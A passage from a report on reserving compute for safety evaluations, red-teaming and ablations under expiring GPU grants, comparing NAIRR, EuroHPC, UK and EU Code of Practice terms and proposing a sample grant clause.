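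A checkpoint from the constant phase will usually score lower than it would after a decay, so a mid-run test may understate a dangerous ability. A trial decay halfway through the run would give a better estimate, but a decay lasting 10% of a 500,000-hour run uses 50,000 hours, which is the whole margin in the example.

Averaging the model's parameters over recent steps takes much less compute. Meterez and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters this way, without a decay phase. Checkpoints from a single run came close to the separately tuned cosine runs at nearly every training length except the shortest. If this holds for large models, a team would have a nearly finished model to test at any point, and a usable one if it lost the cluster early. Hägele and colleagues had earlier found that averaging helped but did not fully replace the decay.

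Teams already using a cosine schedule can shorten or extend it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a model trained on another model's much longer cosine schedule for 90,000 steps, after which the learning rate was lowered to zero over the next 10,000. This worked partly because the early part of a long cosine is almost flat. Ettinger and colleagues extended the schedule for their 7-billion-parameter model, stretching the second half of a schedule meant for 5 trillion tokens to reach 5.93 trillion.

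### Cheaper substitutes

If the checks still don't fit, the team can make some of them smaller. In its small ablations, Hugging Face used 1,000 questions from each large benchmark, one of which has 14,000. Ettinger and colleagues also began with 1,000-question samples, but after measuring how much random variation affected the scores, they switched to full sets where they could. A team could reasonably compromise by using samples during training and the full set at the end. A safety sample should include questions from every category, because a purely random sample may contain very few questions about a rare danger.

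Ablations take less compute on small models. Ettinger and colleagues' small models scored at chance, so they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model starts to choose it. A safety team could also measure the probability of a harmful answer, but it is unclear whether that would predict how a much larger model behaves as an agent.

Ablations can also start from an existing checkpoint. To compare data for the later stages of SmolLM3, Hugging Face took a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on 50 billion more tokens, each with a different mixture. At the pace of the main run, each experiment would take about 1,260 GPU-hours. This method suits questions about late training, but it can't show what would have happened if the team had filtered dangerous text from the start, because the checkpoint has already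 learned from that text.

Another approach is to put several experiments into one run. *Train Once, Answer All* did this with a 1-billion-parameter model, which trained for 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Combining experiments works best when they affect different behaviours. If two changes might both make a model refuse more requests, they need separate runs.

Sequential tests save compute by letting the results decide when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model responds harmfully to 1% of attacks or to 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. After each attack it updates a score:

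score = 1.61 × harmful responses − 0.041 × safe responses

Each unsafe response raises the score by the logarithm of 5%/1%, and each safe one lowers it by the logarithm of 99%/95%. The team stops and concludes that the rate of unsafe responses is 5% if the score reaches 2.94, or 1% if it falls to −2.94. If every response is safe, the test ends after 72 attacks, whereas a test of fixed size needs 181 for the same error rates. The team has to set the rule in advance, because if it checks an ordinary score after every batch and stops when it likes the result, it will pass too many unsafe models. Although 72 safe responses make a rate of 5% unlikely, the rate could still plausibly be 2%. As with other red-teaming statistics, the attacks must be independent.

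### Reporting what the team left out

A report should list the checks the team planned as well as those it ran, so that readers can see which ones it dropped. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether developers tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published scores come from the version they released. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state any limits on time or tokens. A team with an expiring allocation should also explain why it dropped any checks and what it doesn't know as a result.

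For the million-hour example, a statement might read:

> The team had 1,000,000 GPU-hours, ending on 30 June. It planned 850,000 for training and 100,000 for safety checks. Training ran slowly, and the team stopped it at 900,000 hours, after 96% of the planned tokens. On the final checkpoint, it ran all 4,000 evaluation questions and 3,000 red-teaming attempts, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. It completed three of four planned ablations on a smaller model. It omitted the fourth, refusal training without data filtering, because it lost two days to a hardware failure in the last week. The team does not know whether refusal training works without filtering, and it has no compute to run this ablation later.

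The statement is more credible if outsiders can see that the team didn't rewrite its plan afterwards. A team that wants to keep the plan private at first can publish a hash of it, one of the mechanisms *Evaluation Cards* lists. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single word of the plan would change the code. Once the team releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

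## Which grant terms protect hours for safety checks?

A team can ignore a stopping rule it wrote itself. A funder can make that harder by putting the rule in the grant, for example by reserving hours that the team may not spend on training. No major public programme seems to have done this for safety checks, so the case for each term rests on arithmetic and on similar terms that funders use for other purposes.

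### What the main programmes allow now

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States free computing time on government and company machines. It began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. On 1 September 2026, the National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $35 million agreement to continue it, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The NAIRR Pilot tells teams in its slides to finish using their resources within 12 months. Start-up projects, in which teams test their code before asking for more resources, last up to three months, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). Teams that need longer must request an extension through NAIRR's ticketing system, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations*.

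EuroHPC allows extensions only for its larger awards. Under the April 2025 access policy, described in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers* (Maj and Ciżnicki, 2025), a company can extend a Large Scale award once, by up to three months and 10% of the original hours. Fast Lane awards cannot be extended. Scientists have a separate route, which lasts six months according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025).

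In Britain, a team with a 10,000-hour Gateway award can't postpone its start date, and UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances. According to BriCS's *Applying for Access*, the staff who run the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol aren't allowed to add hours or change end dates, and they redirect such requests to whoever made the award.

| Programme | GPU-hours per project | Length | Extension |
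|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | Varies | Up to 3 months | On request |
| NAIRR research | Varies | Up to 12 months | On request |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | None |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | More than 50,000 | Up to 1 year | Once, up to 3 months and 10% |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Varies | 6 months | Once, up to 3 months and 10% to 20% |
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Exceptional cases |
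| UK Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | UKRI decides |
| UK AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | UKRI decides |

None of these programmes seems to let a team carry leftover hours into a new award, and none appears to reserve any of a project's hours for safety checks. Some do encourage related research. EuroHPC's science route has a focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", and the Gateway's suggested topics include resisting attacks and detecting bias. But a team that wins hours for another topic can spend them all on training.

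The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closest to reserving compute for safety. In 2025 it awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can add cloud computing and API credits. The UK government announced up to £5 million of AWS credits for the fund. Staff agree the money and credits with each team individually, taking the project's length into account, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The rules on extensions and leftover credits may therefore also differ between teams.

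This kind of fund protects safety research as a whole, because grantees are unlikely to spend the credits on a commercial chatbot. But it doesn't help a team that trained its model on a different grant and has no hours left to test it.

### Seven possible terms

A team can run out of hours or out of days, and few terms help with both.

| Term | Helps if training uses too many hours? | Helps if training ends too late? | Nearest existing example |
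|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced hours | Yes | No | None known in a compute grant |
| Later end date for checks | No | Yes | None known |
| Extension or carry-over | Only if it adds hours | Yes | EuroHPC Large Scale |
| Release in stages | Partly | Partly | UK Innovator awards |
| Reserve at the computing centre | Yes | No | UK Gateway top-ups |
| Queue priority for evaluations | No | Partly | Paid priority at NLR |
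| Separate award for outside testers | Yes | Yes | Outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice |

### Ring-fenced hours

With ring-fenced hours, the computing centre keeps two balances for each project. The team can spend its general hours on anything but its safety hours only on safety checks, so a training overrun can't use up the safety hours. A ring-fence is also much more precise than OpenAI's 20% pledge, because the team can look up how many hours it has and when they expire.

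Reserved hours may go to waste while other projects queue. The amount wasted depends on the machine. On a shared cluster, the safety hours are only an entry in an account, and the GPUs run other people's jobs until the team needs them. The loss comes when the allocation ends, if the team hasn't used hours that the funder could have awarded to another project. At cloud prices of $2 to $3 an hour, 100,000 unused hours would be worth $200,000 to $300,000. The real loss is smaller if other projects have jobs waiting and enough hours in their own allocations to run them.

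The objection is stronger on a rented cluster. A team with 400 GPUs and a million GPU-hours has the machines for about 104 days, and reserving 100,000 of those hours for safety checks sets aside the last ten and a half days. If the tests aren't ready by then, 9,600 GPU-hours are wasted every day.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. Nearly all of Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 aimed to make the model more capable. A team could run the same experiments, add a short safety test to each and count everything against its safety hours. Suppose the 850,000 hours that a team planned for training include 35,000 hours of such ablations. Moving them into the ring-fence frees 35,000 general hours, exactly enough to cover a 10% overrun. That leaves 65,000 hours for the real safety checks, the same as with no ring-fence.

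To limit how much ordinary work teams charge to hours reserved for safety checks, funders could ask for a list of checks before training starts, with the safety question each one should answer. If an ablation would have run anyway, funders could let teams charge only the extra compute for the safety test to those hours. But staff would have to read the lists, and their time is scarce. UKRI gives Gateway applications only a "light touch review", so ring-fencing 1,000 hours of a 10,000-hour award would probably take more staff time than the protected hours justify.

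The share of hours to protect is also hard to set, because teams' needs vary so much. A flat 10% would be far too much for some teams and too little for others, and teams might treat it as all the testing they have to do. It would be better to take the number from each team's own plan and have reviewers question it if it looks low.

For large grants, the case for ring-fencing is still stronger. In the relabelling example, the team that cheats gets the same checks as a team with no ring-fence, while the honest team keeps all of its checks. A funder can also recover most of the idle hours by asking for them back early enough.

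### More time after the main deadline

A funder can give safety hours a later expiry date than general hours. For example, general hours might expire on 30 June and safety hours on 31 August. The team can then train until the end of June and still have two months to run its safety tests.

This need not take much of the centre's capacity. To use 100,000 GPU hours in 62 days, a team needs about 67 GPUs running continuously, or 1.2% of the 5,448 in Isambard-AI. Centres already keep some accounts open after projects end so that users can retrieve their files. However, the centre would have to find this capacity while new projects are starting, and if many such grants ended on the same day, many teams would be running tests at once every July.

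The main weakness is that the team can no longer act on what it finds. If an evaluation in July reveals a fault in the training data, the team can't retrain because the general hours are gone. The team might also publish the model on 30 June, before the tests, unless the grant requires it to wait for the results.

An ordinary extension moves the end date for all work, not only safety checks. EuroHPC's limits for Large Scale awards would suit the million-hour example, since 10% is 100,000 hours, the full amount planned for checks. But the team has to request the extension and justify it, and if training is still running, it will probably use the extra hours too. A team that expects an extension may also plan a longer training run from the start, much as officials may delay spending money they can roll over.

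Letting projects carry over unused hours has the same drawback, and it is rare. At the end of NERSC's 2023 allocation year, only ALCC projects kept their unused hours, because their awards covered 2023/24 and had months left.

### Release in stages

Some funders hold back part of an award until the team has shown that it can use the machine. The UK's Innovator route offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* (2025). Startup Mag reports that UKRI treats the first month as an assessment period for teams new to the national machines, and withholds the full award until they show that their use is feasible and can scale. (BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* does not currently list the route.) EuroHPC similarly requires companies to complete a smaller project before they apply for a Large Scale award.

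The same method could make teams prepare their safety checks early. The funder would release half the training hours at the start and the other half once the team had tried out its evaluations on an early checkpoint. The funder should hold back training hours rather than safety hours, because a team in a hurry might not mind never receiving its safety hours but can't finish its model without the rest of its training hours.

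The main drawback of review is the delay. A team with 400 GPUs that waits five working days for an answer loses a week of training, or 67,200 GPU-hours. On a shared cluster, the team keeps the hours but may not have enough days left to use them. The funder could avoid the delay by releasing the hours automatically and checking a few projects afterwards. Some teams would then submit a minimal test run, such as ten questions from a public benchmark, which would show that the software works but little else.

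### A reserve at the computing centre

Instead of giving every team its own margin, the centre can keep a common reserve and give hours to teams whose training has overrun. This needs fewer hours in total. Suppose ten teams each have a 30% chance of an overrun that leaves their checks 35,000 hours short. Separate margins for all ten would take 350,000 hours. A common reserve of 175,000 covers five shortfalls, and if the overruns are independent, the chance that no more than five teams need it is:

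P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 5, ≈ 95%

So half the hours protect all the teams about 19 times in 20. That rate would be lower if the overruns had a common cause, such as a long cluster outage, because most teams would then need help at once.

UKRI lets a Gateway team that has used over 90% of its hours ask once for another 50%, if it has enough time left to use them. Suppose a team with 10,000 hours plans to use 8,500 for training and 1,000 for checks, and training overruns by 20%. Training alone now needs 10,200 hours, more than the whole award. With a top-up of 5,000, the team can finish training and have 4,800 hours left for checks. But the 90% rule works against teams that save hours for testing. A team that stops training with 1,000 of its 10,000 hours left has used exactly 90%, so it can't apply until it starts using the hours it saved.

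A reserve also rewards overruns, because a team that planned badly gets extra hours that a careful team doesn't. Restricting the reserve to safety checks would only partly solve this, since a team could spend all its own hours on training and rely on the reserve for the tests. The centre could ask for evidence that the overrun had a cause outside the team's control. It also needs the authority to decide quickly. BriCS may not add hours to national projects, so it could run a reserve at Bristol only if UKRI changed that rule.

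### Priority in the queue

Queue priority takes no hours from anyone, though other users wait a little longer. It suits small evaluations best. A centre could give each project 20 priority jobs to use in its last two weeks, each running on up to eight GPUs for up to two hours. That comes to at most 320 GPU-hours, nearly twice what the GISTBench evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter model used.

Without such a cap, users would soon start labelling their simulations as evaluations. The cap leaves them so little to gain from this that the centre doesn't have to inspect the jobs. The National Laboratory of the Rockies deducts hours at double the normal rate for priority jobs. A team with a large award could easily spare the hours for an evaluation, but a 20,000-hour ablation would use 40,000 hours. Priority doesn't help a team with no hours left, and a high-priority job on 400 GPUs still has to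 wait until 400 GPUs are free.

### A separate award for outside testers

Under the last term in the table, the funder gives hours to a different group, which tests the finished model. Those testers have no training run of their own, so an overrun by the developers can't use up their hours.

Testers need more than compute hours. UKRI's Gateway awards come with no money, so testers have to find funding for their own salaries. They also need a copy of the model, and for ablations they need the training data and code, which the developers may be unwilling to share or may have saved badly. A funder can require the developers to hand over the model, but it can't easily make them answer questions after their grant ends.

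The testers' award can also expire before the model is ready. If it runs from June to August and training finishes in September, the testers can't use it to check the model. A sensible grant would start on the day they receive the model, but current programmes aren't designed for this. Gateway applicants must choose a start date no more than a month after they apply and can't move it after the award, so testers should apply only when the model is nearly ready. They would then wait about a month for access, and UKRI gives priority to applicants who have not used the machines before. EuroHPC's Fast Lane is quicker, at four working days, but is open only to start-ups and smaller companies.

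### What the EU asks of companies

European rules go further than any of these grants in requiring resources for safety tests, but they cover only the developers of the most advanced models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires those developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do so.

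Companies that follow the chapter must give their evaluation teams compute budgets adequate for long test runs, parallel tests and repeated tests. They must also provide adequate staff, including engineers to find software faults and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. The chapter sets no minimum number of GPU-hours or minimum share of the training budget.

The chapter is more specific about time. Teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". This four-week period is an example, so a company could argue for less when it repeats a familiar test.

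A company must give outside evaluators adequate time, compute and access on the same principles. It may skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must also tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources it gave its own evaluators and outside ones. This disclosure may matter more than the requirement that resources be "adequate", because officials will be able to compare companies' budgets.

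The chapter also calls for lighter tests during development, at points a company can define by time or by training compute used. A funder that releases hours in stages could define its stages the same way. A signatory must complete the full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, so if its rented cluster expires halfway through the tests, it has to find more compute or delay the release.

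The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

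Signing the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance either, as the code's objectives state. But the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that gave testers three days would have to justify that, but it would be harder to prove that a compute budget was inadequate, because nobody has defined how much is enough.

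Most teams on public grants will never train a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. Their funders could still copy the chapter's 20 business days and its duty to report what the testers received.

### A sample clause for a million hours

The clause below combines a ring-fence with a later end date and a release in stages.

> The award is 1,000,000 GPU-hours, made up of 900,000 general hours that expire on 30 June 2027 and 100,000 safety hours that expire on 31 August 2027. Before training begins, the team submits a list of evaluations, red-teaming and ablations, with the safety question each one addresses and the hours it needs. The team may spend safety hours only on this list, but may replace one check with another if it tells the computing centre why. The team may use 450,000 general hours immediately and receives the rest when it reports that it has tried out every evaluation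 on an early checkpoint. The centre leaves safety hours out of any pullback. By 31 July 2027, the team returns any safety hours it does not expect to need, and the centre offers them to other projects for safety checks. The team does not release the model until it has finished the listed evaluations and red-teaming, or has published the reasons for leaving any out.

With 400 GPUs, the first 450,000 hours last nearly seven weeks, which should be long enough to get the evaluations working. The two months after June contain more than 40 working days, twice as many as in the EU's example.

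As before, the team plans 850,000 hours of training and 100,000 hours of safety checks. Without the clause, it finishes training first and runs the checks with whatever hours are left.

| Overrun | Hours training needs | Checks without the clause | Checks with the clause | Training given up without the clause | Training given up with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 935,000 | 65,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 0% | 3.7% |
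| 20% | 1,020,000 | 0 hours | 100,000 hours | 2.0% | 11.8% |

The clause passes both tests and reduces training by as much as a stopping rule that the team keeps to. But the team can't back out of the clause in the last week, as it could with a stopping rule.

The later end date matters when the team runs short of days. Suppose a team with 400 GPUs starts two weeks late and has 90 days left before 30 June. Training takes 2,125 hours at the planned speed, or about 88.5 days. Under an ordinary grant, that leaves 35 hours for testing, enough to use 14,000 GPU-hours. The other 136,000 in the account expire. A ring-fence alone would not prevent this. With the later end date as well, the team can run all 100,000 GPU-hours of checks in July and August.

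A funder whose main aim is a capable model may find 11.8% of training too much to give up. It could ring-fence 40,000 hours instead, enough for the evaluations, some red-teaming and perhaps one large ablation. This would make a difference only in large overruns. With a 10% overrun, training would finish in full and the checks would get 65,000 hours, the same as in an ordinary grant. With a 20% overrun, the checks would keep 40,000 hours instead of losing everything, and the team would give up 5.9% of its training.

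The clause would work badly for a commercial rental, where the team would lose access to the machines on the end date and have to book a second, smaller block for July and August. It also relies on the team's honesty about what counts as a safety check. If training doesn't produce a usable model by 30 June, 100,000 hours of testing are of little use, so the team has to offer them back by the end of July. If it returned 60,000, other projects could use them all by the end of August on about 81 GPUs.

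Funders could try this with little change to current practice. The extra two months and 100,000 hours fit within the extension that EuroHPC already allows for a Large Scale award of this size. The team would get the time without having to ask for it, but could not use it for training.
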